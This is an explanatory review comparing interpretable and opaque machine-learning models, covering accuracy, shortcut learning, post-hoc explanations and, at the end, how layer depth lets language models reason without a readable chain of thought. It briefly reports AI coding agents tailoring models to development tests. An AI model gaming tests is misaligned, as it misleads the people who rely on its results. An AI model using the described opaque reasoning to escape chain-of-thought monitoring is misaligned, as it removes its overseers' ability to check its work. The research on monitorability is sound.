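The same rule can also be written as a longer list of conditions that must all hold, such as "A or C or E" and "A or C or F". A fast method can find such a list by starting with every possible three-part condition and deleting any that an approved loan violates. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 40 possible statements, since each feature can be present or absent, and 40³ = 64,000 ways to fill the three places in a condition. The final list may be accurate, but it could be far too long for anyone to read.

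### Margins on tables of data

Direct comparisons on tabular data mostly find small gaps in accuracy. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested three opaque and four interpretable models on two public policy problems. The models had to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail their final year, and which of 21,613 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000.

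The comparison used overall accuracy and precision among the top 25 percent, which is the share of correct predictions among the quarter of cases that a model ranks highest. This precision matters when a school can tutor only a quarter of its students or tax assessors can inspect only a quarter of the houses.

| Problem | Measure | Best opaque model | Best interpretable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Accuracy | 89% | 88% |
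| Students | Precision in top 25% | 77% | 77% |
| Houses | Accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Houses | Precision in top 25% | 85% | 78% |

The seven-point gap in the last row matters in practice. If assessors inspected a quarter of the houses, about 5,400, the opaque model would correctly pick out nearly 380 more of the expensive ones. Two models with almost the same overall accuracy can therefore differ more in the cases that people act on.

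Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understand interpretable models better than opaque ones. They showed models to 168 people working in education and 168 working in property, and asked them to predict a model's output and name its most important feature. People did about equally well with both kinds, and found the interpretable models more confusing. When they saw a decision tree diagram, they often chose the feature at the top, even when it was not the most important.

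The second task was itself confusing, because people saw one student or house but had to name the feature that mattered most overall. The tasks also tested whether people knew what a model would do rather than how it worked. Even so, the results suggest that people can see a model's whole mechanism and still not understand it.

*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier experiment by Johansson and colleagues on 16 pharmaceutical classification tasks. The best opaque method was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. On average, it beat the best interpretable method by less than 5 percent in accuracy and less than 0.1 in AUC. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives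 an AUC of 0.5.

A larger study covered nearly 100 datasets, according to an article by one of its researchers in INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine. An interpretable model could replace an opaque one with no loss of accuracy on almost 70 percent of the datasets, but it was less accurate on the rest.

The opaque models in the policy and pharmaceutical studies were collections of decision trees, so those results don't measure the benefit of hidden layers. Evidence from medicine is more relevant. *Interpretable Predictive Models for Healthcare via Rational Logistic Regression* (2024) notes that logistic regression often matches deep learning when predicting outcomes from patient records. One suggested reason is that a hospital database typically covers only a few hundred thousand patients, which is small for deep learning.

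Garouani and colleagues' experiments also suggest that simple rules help most when data are scarce. They built rules into a three-layer network that predicted whether people in a US census earned more than $50,000. The rules raised accuracy from 85.5 to 85.9 percent when the network trained on 70 percent of the data, and from 83.6 to 85.1 percent when it trained on 30 percent. Results were similar for DNA sequences. Wrong rules reduced accuracy on both tasks, so rules help only if they fit the problem.

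These margins may not hold for the newest models, called tabular foundation models, which none of the comparisons above included. These networks train on many tables in advance and then make predictions for a new one. Researchers have begun to study how they fail. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), for example, is about detecting harmful shifts in the data these models receive.

Interpretable models are improving too. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), AI coding agents designed new models for tabular data that improved both predictive performance and an interpretability score. However, an AI agent rather than a person took the interpretability tests. Some designs scored much lower on new tests than on those available during development, which suggests the coding agents had partly tailored the models to the development tests.

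### Images and language

Rudin's argument is weakest for images, where she agrees that deep learning has brought major gains. A linear model gives each pixel a fixed weight, but the same pixel may show a bird's wing in one photograph and sky in another. Mumuni and Mumuni write that people can learn little from a single pixel about why a model made its decision. A linear model on raw pixels is therefore inaccurate and hard to interpret, even though anyone can read its weights.

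Rudin's alternative is to make part of a deep network interpretable. Her colleagues added a layer that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network adds up these similarities to choose a species, so the comparisons are part of its computation. The modified network was about as accurate as the original. But ordinary hidden layers still determine what counts as similar, so people can follow only the last part of the decision.

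*This Reads Like That* (2023) applied the same idea to text and measured its effect on accuracy. The researchers replaced the final layer of two language models, BERT and GPT-2, with one that compares a text with typical examples.

| Model | Task | Usual final layer | Comparison with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Film reviews | 85.1% | 82.1% |
| BERT | News topics | 90.3% | 86.4% |
| GPT-2 | Film reviews | 77.9% | 75.4% |
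| GPT-2 | News topics | 89.5% | 87.3% |

The interpretable layer lowered accuracy by two to four points. Using more examples would recover some of this loss, but people would have more comparisons to follow. The models shared the same underlying language network, so the loss came from the final layer, not from a difference in depth.

Simple models do better with text when individual words carry most of the meaning. *Attention is Not Always What You Need* (2023) found that a linear classifier was about as accurate as language models on specialised documents, in which words have precise meanings. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) reports good results from a linear regression that predicted test scores from the topics in college admissions essays. One easily interpreted result was that students who wrote about debating tended to have higher scores.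 Neither approach is suited to writing summaries or answering open questions, where the meaning depends on how words fit together.

### Interpretable models on shifted data

Few studies compare interpretable models with neural networks on shifted data. In three relevant studies, interpretable models did better on patient records, nearly matched opaque models in the physical sciences, and could do better in engineering.

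In *Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction*, John, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared logistic regression, XGBoost (a method that combines many decision trees), a residual network and a transformer. They used eleven medical databases from North America, Europe and Asia, training the models on six to predict dementia, lung cancer and bipolar disorder, then testing them on the others.

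On unseen patients from the same database, logistic regression, XGBoost and two deep networks did not differ significantly in AUC. On patients from other databases, logistic regression and XGBoost did significantly better than both deep networks. This appears to support the claim that opaque models lose more performance on new data. But there were at most 16 comparisons within databases and many more between them, so a real difference within databases could have gone undetected.

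The amount of data is a better explanation for the result than transparency, since XGBoost is also opaque and did as well as logistic regression. The deep networks fell behind when trained on the four smaller databases, one of which had only 41 cases of lung cancer. All four methods did equally well on new data when trained on the two largest databases, one of which had over 300,000 cases of dementia. The transformer may also have been at a disadvantage because John and colleagues removed the order of events from patients' records so that every method could use the data.

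*Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning* (Muckley, Saal and colleagues, 2023) compared interpretable and opaque models on nine scientific datasets, with targets ranging from concrete strength to fish weight. The interpretable model was a straight line based on a single formula. A computer found each formula by multiplying and combining the original inputs in 500,000 random ways and keeping the combination that best tracked the target. The opaque models were a random forest and a neural network.

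To make the test data differ from the training data, the researchers grouped similar examples into clusters and tested the models on clusters they had not trained on. They scored each model by dividing its typical error by the spread of the true values, so a score of 0 is perfect and 1 is about as bad as always guessing the average.

| Test data | Straight line | Opaque models | Share of tests the straight line won |
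|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 0.67 | 0.33 | 13% |
| New clusters | 0.81 | 0.77 | About 40% |

The opaque models' error more than doubled on new clusters, while the straight-line model's rose by about a fifth. The opaque models were therefore more brittle, but they were still slightly more accurate on the new clusters and usually the better choice for them.

The comparison also gave the straight line some advantage, because the computer chose each formula using a separate set of clusters that the opaque models did not use. This favoured formulas that worked beyond the training data. In most cases, adding the formula to a model's inputs improved its predictions on new clusters or left them unchanged, so the benefit may come partly from the formula and not from a person's ability to read it. The neural network had only one hidden layer, so the study provides little evidence about depth.

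In physics, an interpretable model can have the same mathematical form as the system it describes. Arzani, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and generalizing deep learning in physics-based problems with functional linear models*, used models that compute an output u from an input f as

u(x) = ∫ ψ(x, ξ) f(ξ) dξ.

If f is the load along a beam and u is how far the beam bends, then ψ(x, ξ) describes how much a load at ξ bends the beam at x. The method chooses ψ from a library of simple functions. Many physical systems follow linear equations whose exact solutions have this form, so the model may still work for loads unlike any in its training data.

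On problems involving solids, fluids and transport, these models were about as accurate as deep networks and could be more accurate on shifted data. Their form is a likely reason, since a model with the right equation should extrapolate well whether or not people understand it. Arzani and colleagues also trained some of the models to imitate a neural network and explain it. If such a model is more accurate than the network on new data, its predictions must differ from the network's, so it does not faithfully explain the network's behaviour on those data.

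For images, the closest evidence is Miller and colleagues' finding that logistic regression lay on the same trend line as deep networks.

Using fewer inputs can also reduce a model's exposure to data-entry errors. Rudin notes that clerks sometimes mistype COMPAS inputs. If they mistype one entry in 100, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3 percent of forms with three entries. The shorter form would have this advantage even if the model using it were secret.

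The evidence for text is less direct. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) trained a language model to detect hate speech while steering its explanations toward the words that people had marked as important. The researchers then tested it on a different collection of hateful tweets. Accuracy on those tweets generally rose as the model's explanations became more like people's. In one version it rose by 1.3 percent, while accuracy on the original data fell by 3.6 percent.

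All versions used the same network, so the experiment didn't compare an interpretable model with a deep one. The training may have helped by directing the network towards words that matter in both collections. People can find an explanation plausible even if it isn't faithful to how the network works, so the gain on new data doesn't show that anyone understood the network better.

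## Whether explanations expose shortcuts before a model fails on new data

Even if opacity doesn't make a network brittle, it may hide the brittleness until the data change. Explanations can reveal the problem earlier only if they expose shortcuts that people weren't already looking for. They also have to improve on the simpler precaution of testing the model on a few labelled examples from the new source.

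### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and send the others home with antibiotics. About one in ten patients died. Neural networks were the most accurate method, but Caruana (2017) recalls in *Transparent ML* that the team chose to use logistic regression on patients instead, because of what another program had learned.

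One of the readable rules that program produced was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern in the data was real. Doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia very high-risk, so they treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner.

The rule becomes dangerous when a hospital acts on it. Suppose 5 percent of asthmatics die with intensive treatment and 20 percent would die without it. A model trained on hospital records learns the 5 percent figure and recommends sending asthmatics home, where 20 percent would die. Acting on the model therefore changes the relationship it learned between asthma and death. Testing it on more patients from hospitals that also treat asthmatics intensively would only confirm the rule, so a small labelled sample would not have exposed the problem. A doctor who read the rule could see at once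 that it was wrong.

Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with a generalised additive model, which has the form

y = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Each feature in the model has its own curve, so a person can see how much each value adds to the predicted risk. Some versions also include terms for pairs of features. The pneumonia data date from 1989 and contain 46 features (Caruana, 2022, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*).

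This readable model had learned bad rules too. It rated patients with asthma, chest pain or heart disease as lower-risk. The older rule-learning program had missed the chest pain and heart disease patterns, so reading one model had not revealed everything that another might learn from the same data. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* says the 1990s neural network had probably learned those two patterns as well, although nobody knew it at the time.

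The model learned a bad rule, but because the model was readable, the rule was easy to find and change. A person can raise the contribution of asthma without changing any other curve. The 2022 talk describes correcting the curve for patients over 100 by forcing the predicted risk to move in only one direction with age.

The case supports the idea that opacity hides failures, but the evidence has one gap. The researchers used models they could read to infer what the neural network had learned, and did not find it inside the network itself.

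### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems to train and test convolutional networks. Of these X-rays, 112,120 came from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. They trained networks on several groups of patients, then compared performance on unseen X-rays from the training hospitals with performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The pneumonia classifier described earlier, which learned to identify hospitals partly from metal tokens, comes from this study. Because the study included outside hospitals, it could expose the loss of accuracy without any explanation of the network.

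Identifying the hospital can help a model predict pneumonia. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 scans, and 300 scans from the first show pneumonia but only 10 from the second do. A model that uses only the hospital, and rates every scan from the first as riskier, has an AUC of about 0.78. At a single new hospital, its AUC would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined deep networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. They found that the networks relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and failed at new hospitals. According to *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, the team found the shortcuts with explanation methods and generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce realistic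 images by trying to fool another.

DeGrave and colleagues blame the way researchers had assembled the training data, which they call a nearly ideal setting for learning shortcuts. For example, if most scans with COVID-19 came from one source and most scans without it from another, anything that identified the source would predict the diagnosis. They also warn that testing on outside data does not prove that a network relies on signs of disease. A shortcut may also work at the outside hospital, so the network could pass the test and still fail somewhere else.

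A reassuring explanation can be misleading, because a heat map can mark the right part of an image without showing which property of that part the network uses. *Impact of Lung Segmentation* describes a network whose heat maps highlighted areas of the lung that radiologists also considered important for COVID-19, but its developers still found evidence of bias in their database.

People can also find shortcuts without explaining the diagnostic network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses separate networks, each built to detect one possible cue, such as the sharpness or contrast of an image. If a detector can tell scans with COVID-19 from scans without it, its cue is a potential shortcut in that dataset. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections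 curated by medical professionals. This method can check the data before anyone trains a diagnostic network, but it can find only the cues that someone has built a detector for.

A loss of accuracy does not by itself identify a shortcut. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a COVID-19 network's AUC was 0.76 on X-rays from one set of patients and 0.67 on those from another set at the same institution. The second set covered almost a year of additional scans. The difference could reflect changes in patients, treatment or equipment, or harder cases.

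### Planting a shortcut and looking for it

DeGrave and colleagues already suspected that something was wrong. The same limitation applies to other well-known demonstrations, such as one that used an explanation method to show that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations also help someone who doesn't know what to look for.

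The training images of a single class were given one of three artificial cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. The images were hand X-rays (used to estimate bone age), knee X-rays, and photographs of dogs. The networks trained on them were a six-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-50.

To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if it then assigned more than 85 percent of those images to the class associated with the cue. Normal networks reassigned fewer than 10 percent to that class.

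They then applied three kinds of post-hoc explanation. The first was saliency maps, which they made with four methods. The second, TCAV, measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user specifies. The third ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction.

When the researchers knew the tag was the cue and looked at images that contained it, most saliency maps marked it. But the maps also marked the tag for normal networks that ignored it. The table shows each map's similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag. Scores above 0.75 indicate high similarity.

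| Method | Bone age, network uses tag | Bone age, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dog photographs, the scores hardly depended on whether the network used the tag. With plain gradients, the network that ignored the tag produced a map slightly closer to the ideal. A person who saw the tag highlighted would have little basis for saying which network used it.

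TCAV gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but was less reliable at detecting the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the results for normal networks and networks with a shortcut were statistically indistinguishable. Similarly, the rankings of training images revealed the cue only if someone chose to examine an image that contained it.

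Explanations are harder to evaluate when nobody knows the cue. Adebayo and colleagues compared the saliency maps that networks with and without the shortcut gave for images lacking the cue, reasoning that very similar maps would give no warning. For the tag in the bone-age task, three of the four methods had similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39, so the maps did differ. But a hospital has no shortcut-free copy of its network for comparison, and a different-looking map of an untagged hand doesn't suggest that the network relies on a tag.

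### What people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model, and only some learned in advance about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Shortcut network, not warned | Shortcut network, warned | Normal network, not warned | Normal network, warned |
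|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV results tended to reject the network with the shortcut. Without a warning, people who saw an explanation rated that network 3, one point lower than people who saw none did. A 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop a hospital from using a faulty network. People who saw influential training images also gave the normal network a 3, so their doubts did not depend on the shortcut.

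*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing how well explanation methods of every type do this. The disagreement is about how much information about a shortcut an explanation contains. The user study gives more direct evidence on a separate question, whether a person who hasn't been warned about the shortcut would notice that information.

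Unlike these networks, the pneumonia model had 46 named features, so a doctor could compare each one with medical knowledge. A saliency map covers one image at a time, and the viewer has to guess which property of the marked area matters.

### Explanations that stop fitting when the data change

An explanation can also be accurate on familiar data and wrong on shifted data. Researchers often study a simplified version of a network because it is easier to understand, such as one that keeps only the directions in which the network's activations vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these versions still behave like the original network on new data.

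Two-layer transformers were trained on correctly nested strings with 20 types of bracket and at most ten levels of nesting. The models had to predict closing brackets whose opening partners were at least ten positions earlier. To do this, the second layer uses the nesting depth to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

Friedman and colleagues simplified the signals that determine which parts of the input this layer uses, keeping only four dimensions. The simplified model gave nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have wrongly expected the original to fail on new arrangements.

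A simplification can also lead people to trust the original model too much. The researchers tried one in which the layer attends to only one position instead of several. It matched the original on familiar strings and on new arrangements. But on strings with more than ten levels of nesting, where the original's accuracy was about 75 percent, the simplified model was slightly more accurate.

This seems to happen because simplification keeps the strongest signals in the familiar data. For example, the simplified activations showed whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth but lost finer distinctions that the original model needed for unfamiliar strings. Fitting the simplification to some shifted data might help, but a weak signal can be essential in any dataset.

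A more practical test gave similar results. Four-layer models trained on Java code predicted the next character in Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on the three unfamiliar languages, and the gap was largest when a name from earlier in the code appeared again. For these names, simplifying one attention head (a part of an attention step that picks out one kind of information) reduced agreement to 75 percent on Java and to as little as 61 percent on another language. But there was no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, so not every change in the data lowers agreement.

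These models were all small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. Their results still strengthen Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations, because an explanation may be right in every case anyone checked and still be wrong about new data, where people need it most.

### Ranking models with ten examples

A stricter test of an explanation is whether it improves predictions of how well a model will do on new data. In *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2022) compared explanations directly with a small labelled sample. They took language models that did about equally well on familiar text and tried to use ten examples to rank them by accuracy on shifted text.

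Comparing models by counting their correct answers is noisy when there are few examples. Suppose two models are right 80 and 90 percent of the time on the new text, and their errors are independent. A test on ten examples would rank them correctly about 62 percent of the time, produce a tie 21 percent of the time and reverse them 16 percent of the time. With 100 examples, the ranking would be correct about 97 percent of the time.

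The alternative uses token attributions, which estimate how much each word contributed to an answer. In one task, a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. The shifted examples pair sentences with swapped words, such as "flights from Rome to Oslo" and "flights from Oslo to Rome", to catch models that only check whether the words overlap. Singhal and colleagues ranked the models by the average attribution of the swapped words.

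In two other tasks, a model decides whether one sentence implies another. Some shifted examples test for models that accept any sequence of words copied from the first sentence. "The dog behind the child barked" contains "the child barked" but doesn't imply it. Others copy a complete clause, such as "the train stopped" from "if the train stopped, we got off". The table shows how often each method ranked a pair of models correctly.

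| Shifted examples | Accuracy on ten labelled examples | Best attribution score | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | 88.7% | 91.4% | 2.7 |
| Copied word sequences | 90.6% | 91.3% | 0.7 |
| Copied clauses | 81.6% | 87.1% | 5.5 |

These attribution scores all depend on knowing which shortcut the new examples are designed to catch. General-purpose scores, which don't target a particular shortcut, mostly ranked between 50 and 75 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Someone who doesn't know how the data will change therefore does better with ten labels than with a general-purpose explanation. The participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study faced much the same difficulty.

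Attribution scores can still help to rank models with very similar accuracy. In a task with artificial cues, two models were 95 and 98 percent accurate on the shifted data. An attribution score always ranked them correctly, whereas accuracy on ten examples did so only 58 percent of the time. Another advantage is that calculating the scores requires examples of the new text but not the correct answers.

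Most of these models shared an architecture and differed in training. When Singhal and colleagues compared models with different architectures, accuracy on ten examples ranked only 61 percent of pairs correctly, while attribution scores ranked 69 to 83 percent correctly. But each dataset had only three pairs. One score ranked one pair correctly almost every time and another wrongly every time, which suggests that it reflected a difference between architectures unrelated to accuracy.

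### Attention patterns and the bracket rules

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* goes further by predicting behaviour from familiar data alone. Its main experiment used 270 small transformers trained on the bracket task described at the start, in which counting brackets and checking their nesting give the same answers on the training data. All reached at least 99 percent accuracy on familiar strings.

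The researchers looked for attention heads that track where nesting fails. The string "())(" has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but it cannot nest properly because closing brackets outnumber opening ones by the third position. If a head consistently distinguishes such positions from the others in familiar strings, the model may be checking the nesting.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head classified most of the new strings by the nesting rule. The absence of such a head was less informative, since about a third of the models that followed the rule did not have one.

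Depth strongly affected which rule a model learned. No one-layer model learned to check nesting, two-layer models usually leaned towards the nesting rule, and three-layer models varied widely. Adding a second layer therefore improved the models' behaviour on new strings, but adding a third did not improve it further.

As a result, knowing how a model was built could be more useful than looking inside it. When the researchers predicted which rules held-out models followed, the attention heads gave an AUC of 0.85, while depth, width and one training setting gave 0.95. The heads did better only for models with a combination of depth and training setting that the predictor had not seen. For those models, the heads gave an AUC of 0.73, and the design choices gave 0.54, which is close to guessing. A second experiment, on 79 language models that turned statements into questions, used one design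 throughout, so design differences could not help predict the rules. In that experiment, a similar attention pattern gave an AUC of 0.76.

Attention patterns that predicted a behaviour did not necessarily cause it. The researchers removed the patterns by forcing the attention heads to spread their attention evenly. In models with one type of nesting-related head, this made the model follow the nesting rule less, as expected. In models with the more common type, it made the model follow the rule more, so those heads had been reducing the behaviour they predicted. The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average. Testing a component on familiar data can therefore fail to show how much it matters on new data.

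The study did not compare its method with testing on a small labelled sample, which would be hard to improve on in this setting. If a model consistently follows one of the two rules, testing it on the single string ")(" is enough to tell which. Attention patterns are more useful when nobody has an example of the new data or knows how it might differ. But the researchers chose these patterns because they already knew the two candidate rules.

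### Checking one answer at a time

Testing a model on a labelled sample gives an estimate of how often it is right, but doesn't show which of its answers outside the sample are wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to identify those wrong answers from the model's internal computation. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has eight billion parameters.

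In one task, the model decides whether an item's price lies between two limits. A correct method checks the price against each limit. Earlier research had found where the model represents the results of these checks. Huang and colleagues copied one such result from the model's processing of a new question into its processing of several other questions it had answered correctly. If the answers to those questions changed as the method predicts, the model had probably carried out the check properly on the new question. The new answer's score is the share of those answers that changed as predicted, so 18 out of 20 would give 0.9.

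They tested this score on ten kinds of shift across five tasks, including typing errors, rephrased questions and names in another language. On average, it improved the AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones by 13.84 percent over existing methods, and it did best on eight of the ten shifts. When the price question used a different currency format, the score's AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.63 for the best score based on the model's own confidence. The gap was much smaller for multiple-choice questions with distracting text, where the AUCs were 0.81 and 0.77.

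The multiple-choice questions cover many subjects, so researchers know little about how a model answers them. The gains were largest when researchers understood the mechanism best, which is good evidence that understanding a network can help people anticipate its errors on shifted data.

Huang and colleagues compared their score with confidence measures and other internal signals, but not with a labelled sample from the shifted data. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a high AUC means the score can sort answers by reliability, not that it can estimate what share of a new batch is correct. A labelled sample could provide that estimate. The method is also slower because it runs the model repeatedly for every answer.

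### Judging an interpretation by its predictions

Researchers have also tried to detect shortcuts by training probes on the features that sparse autoencoders extract from a network. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that such probes showed promise in earlier tests when labels were scarce or unreliable, particularly if the shortcut was simple. On shifted data, the probes often gave no benefit. Those results therefore give no reason to expect the probes to do better than a small labelled sample.

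One problem is that the features researchers find depend on the data they use. In an example that Lee and colleagues cite, researchers looked for a feature associated with refusing harmful requests. They found it with text formatted as conversations, but not with ordinary web text, even though they were studying the same language model.

Lee and colleagues argue that an interpretation should count as a form of evaluation only if it could be proved wrong, holds up when other researchers repeat the work or change the inputs, and predicts what the model will do in new conditions.

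They illustrate this with a model that translates English into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" has a gender. Suppose every doctor in the training data is male and every male is a doctor. A unit that becomes active for these people might represent either "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model is choosing the gender from the profession. The explanation is underspecified, just as a model can be: both interpretations fit all the familiar data, so we would need examples that separate profession from gender to tell which is right.

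Lee and colleagues judge that none of the four families of methods they assess clearly meets all three standards. They rate sparse autoencoders and probes as possibly predictive, and attention patterns as not predictive. The bracket experiments are evidence against that last rating, at least for small models and two known rules. The assessment is a judgement about the field, not a measurement, but their standard is useful because it provides a way to test claims to understand a network.

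### Finding, predicting and repairing

A person can find a shortcut only if the explanation identifies the cue and they know enough to recognise that the cue is wrong. The asthma rule met both conditions. Adebayo and colleagues' saliency maps often failed to identify the cue because they marked tags that the network ignored.

Shortcuts are easier to find once the new data are available. In *Deephys*, Sarkar, Groth and colleagues (2023) built a tool that shows which images most strongly activate a unit in familiar data and in shifted data. They trained a network on handwritten digits in which every digit had its own colour, then swapped the colours. Some units still responded to the same colour even though it now belonged to a different digit, which exposed the shortcut. The tool can explain a failure, but anyone who has the shifted images can also label a few and measure the failure directly.

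Predicting how much accuracy a model will lose requires knowing both its shortcut and how often the new data will trigger it. Suppose a pneumonia network is right on 90 percent of scans without a metal token and on 50 percent of scans with one. If a new hospital puts tokens on 10 percent of its scans, the network's accuracy there will be 86 percent. If the hospital puts them on 80 percent, accuracy will be 58 percent. The explanation of the network is the same in both cases because only the share of scans with tokens differs.

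Measuring the loss of accuracy on a labelled sample requires none of this knowledge. Miller and colleagues' tumour detectors were equally accurate on familiar images but differed widely on images from a new hospital. A detector with 50 percent accuracy would get at least 15 of 20 labelled images right only about 2 percent of the time, while one with 95 percent accuracy would almost always do so. Twenty labelled images would therefore be enough to distinguish the worst detectors from the best, but not those with similar accuracy.

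Fixing a shortcut depends on being able to change the part of the model that the explanation identifies. In a generalised additive model, people can edit a single curve. Lee and colleagues describe a comparable design for neural networks, which first predict concepts chosen by experts and then use them to reach an answer. When experts corrected the predicted concepts for X-rays of arthritic knees, the network's answers improved significantly. But the design requires experts to choose and label the concepts in advance, and the concepts rarely transfer to another task.

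Changing an ordinary network is less reliable. Adjusting its activations along a direction that seems to represent a concept can work on some inputs, fail on others and affect unrelated behaviour. It can also have the opposite of the expected effect. In the bracket models, removing a pattern associated with the right rule sometimes made a model follow that rule more closely. After any such repair, people would still need labelled examples from the new source to check that it had worked.

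## Layer count and hidden reasoning in language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is an explanation people can read without special tools. Layer count limits how much a model can work out between one written word and the next. Adding layers, or running the same layers several times, lets the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

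### Why long reasoning passes through text

A language model produces one token at a time, and each token takes one pass through the layers. Information moves only from lower layers to higher ones within a pass. Attention lets a layer use earlier positions in the text, but only what lower layers computed there. The last layer's results can therefore reach the first layer only as a written token, which the model reads on its next pass. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that a model therefore has to write out its reasoning when a task is hard enough.

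Suppose a model must apply the rule "double it and subtract 3" twelve times, starting with 5, and each layer can apply the rule once. A four-layer model reaches 35 in its first pass and has to write it down. It starts the second pass from 35 and reaches 515, then reaches the answer, 8,195, on the third. A reader can check the two intermediate results. A 12-layer model could reach 8,195 in one pass without writing any intermediate results.

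However, layers are an awkward unit for measuring this. Applying the rule twelve times is the same as subtracting 3, multiplying by 4,096 and adding 3, so a model that had learned this shortcut would need fewer steps. What counts as a layer is also unclear. For example, an attention step involves a longer chain of arithmetic than one that only rescales the activations.

### Measuring depth with circuits

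Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) borrow the idea of circuit depth from complexity theory in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They describe a model as a circuit of simple operations, each of which combines two numbers or applies a function such as ReLU to a single number. The circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output, so operations that can happen at the same time add only one step. Adding eight numbers has a depth of three, because adding them in pairs gives four sums, then two, then one.

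A model's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, even if the model's own circuit is deeper. The circuit's size can grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of parameters. Without this limit, a huge table listing the answer to every possible input could make a model look much shallower than it is. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, but any circuit within the size limit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the depth.

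Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate how depth is counted with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four relu units and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies relu, for a depth of 2. Each unit in the next layer multiplies four numbers by weights, adds them in two rounds and applies relu, for a depth of 4. The output needs one multiplication and two rounds of addition, which adds a depth of 3 and brings the total to 9.

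Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computational path that does not pass through anything people can read. Suppose a network with a depth of 9 runs 100 times, taking its previous output as its next input. If every output appears as readable text, the opaque serial depth is 9, however many times the network runs. If every tenth output appears, it is up to 90. If only the last output appears, it is up to 900. The network does the same calculations in all three cases, but people can check fewer of the intermediate results when fewer outputs are readable.

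### Bounds for real models

For Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these upper bounds by hand, treating every written token as readable:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 | 8,754 |
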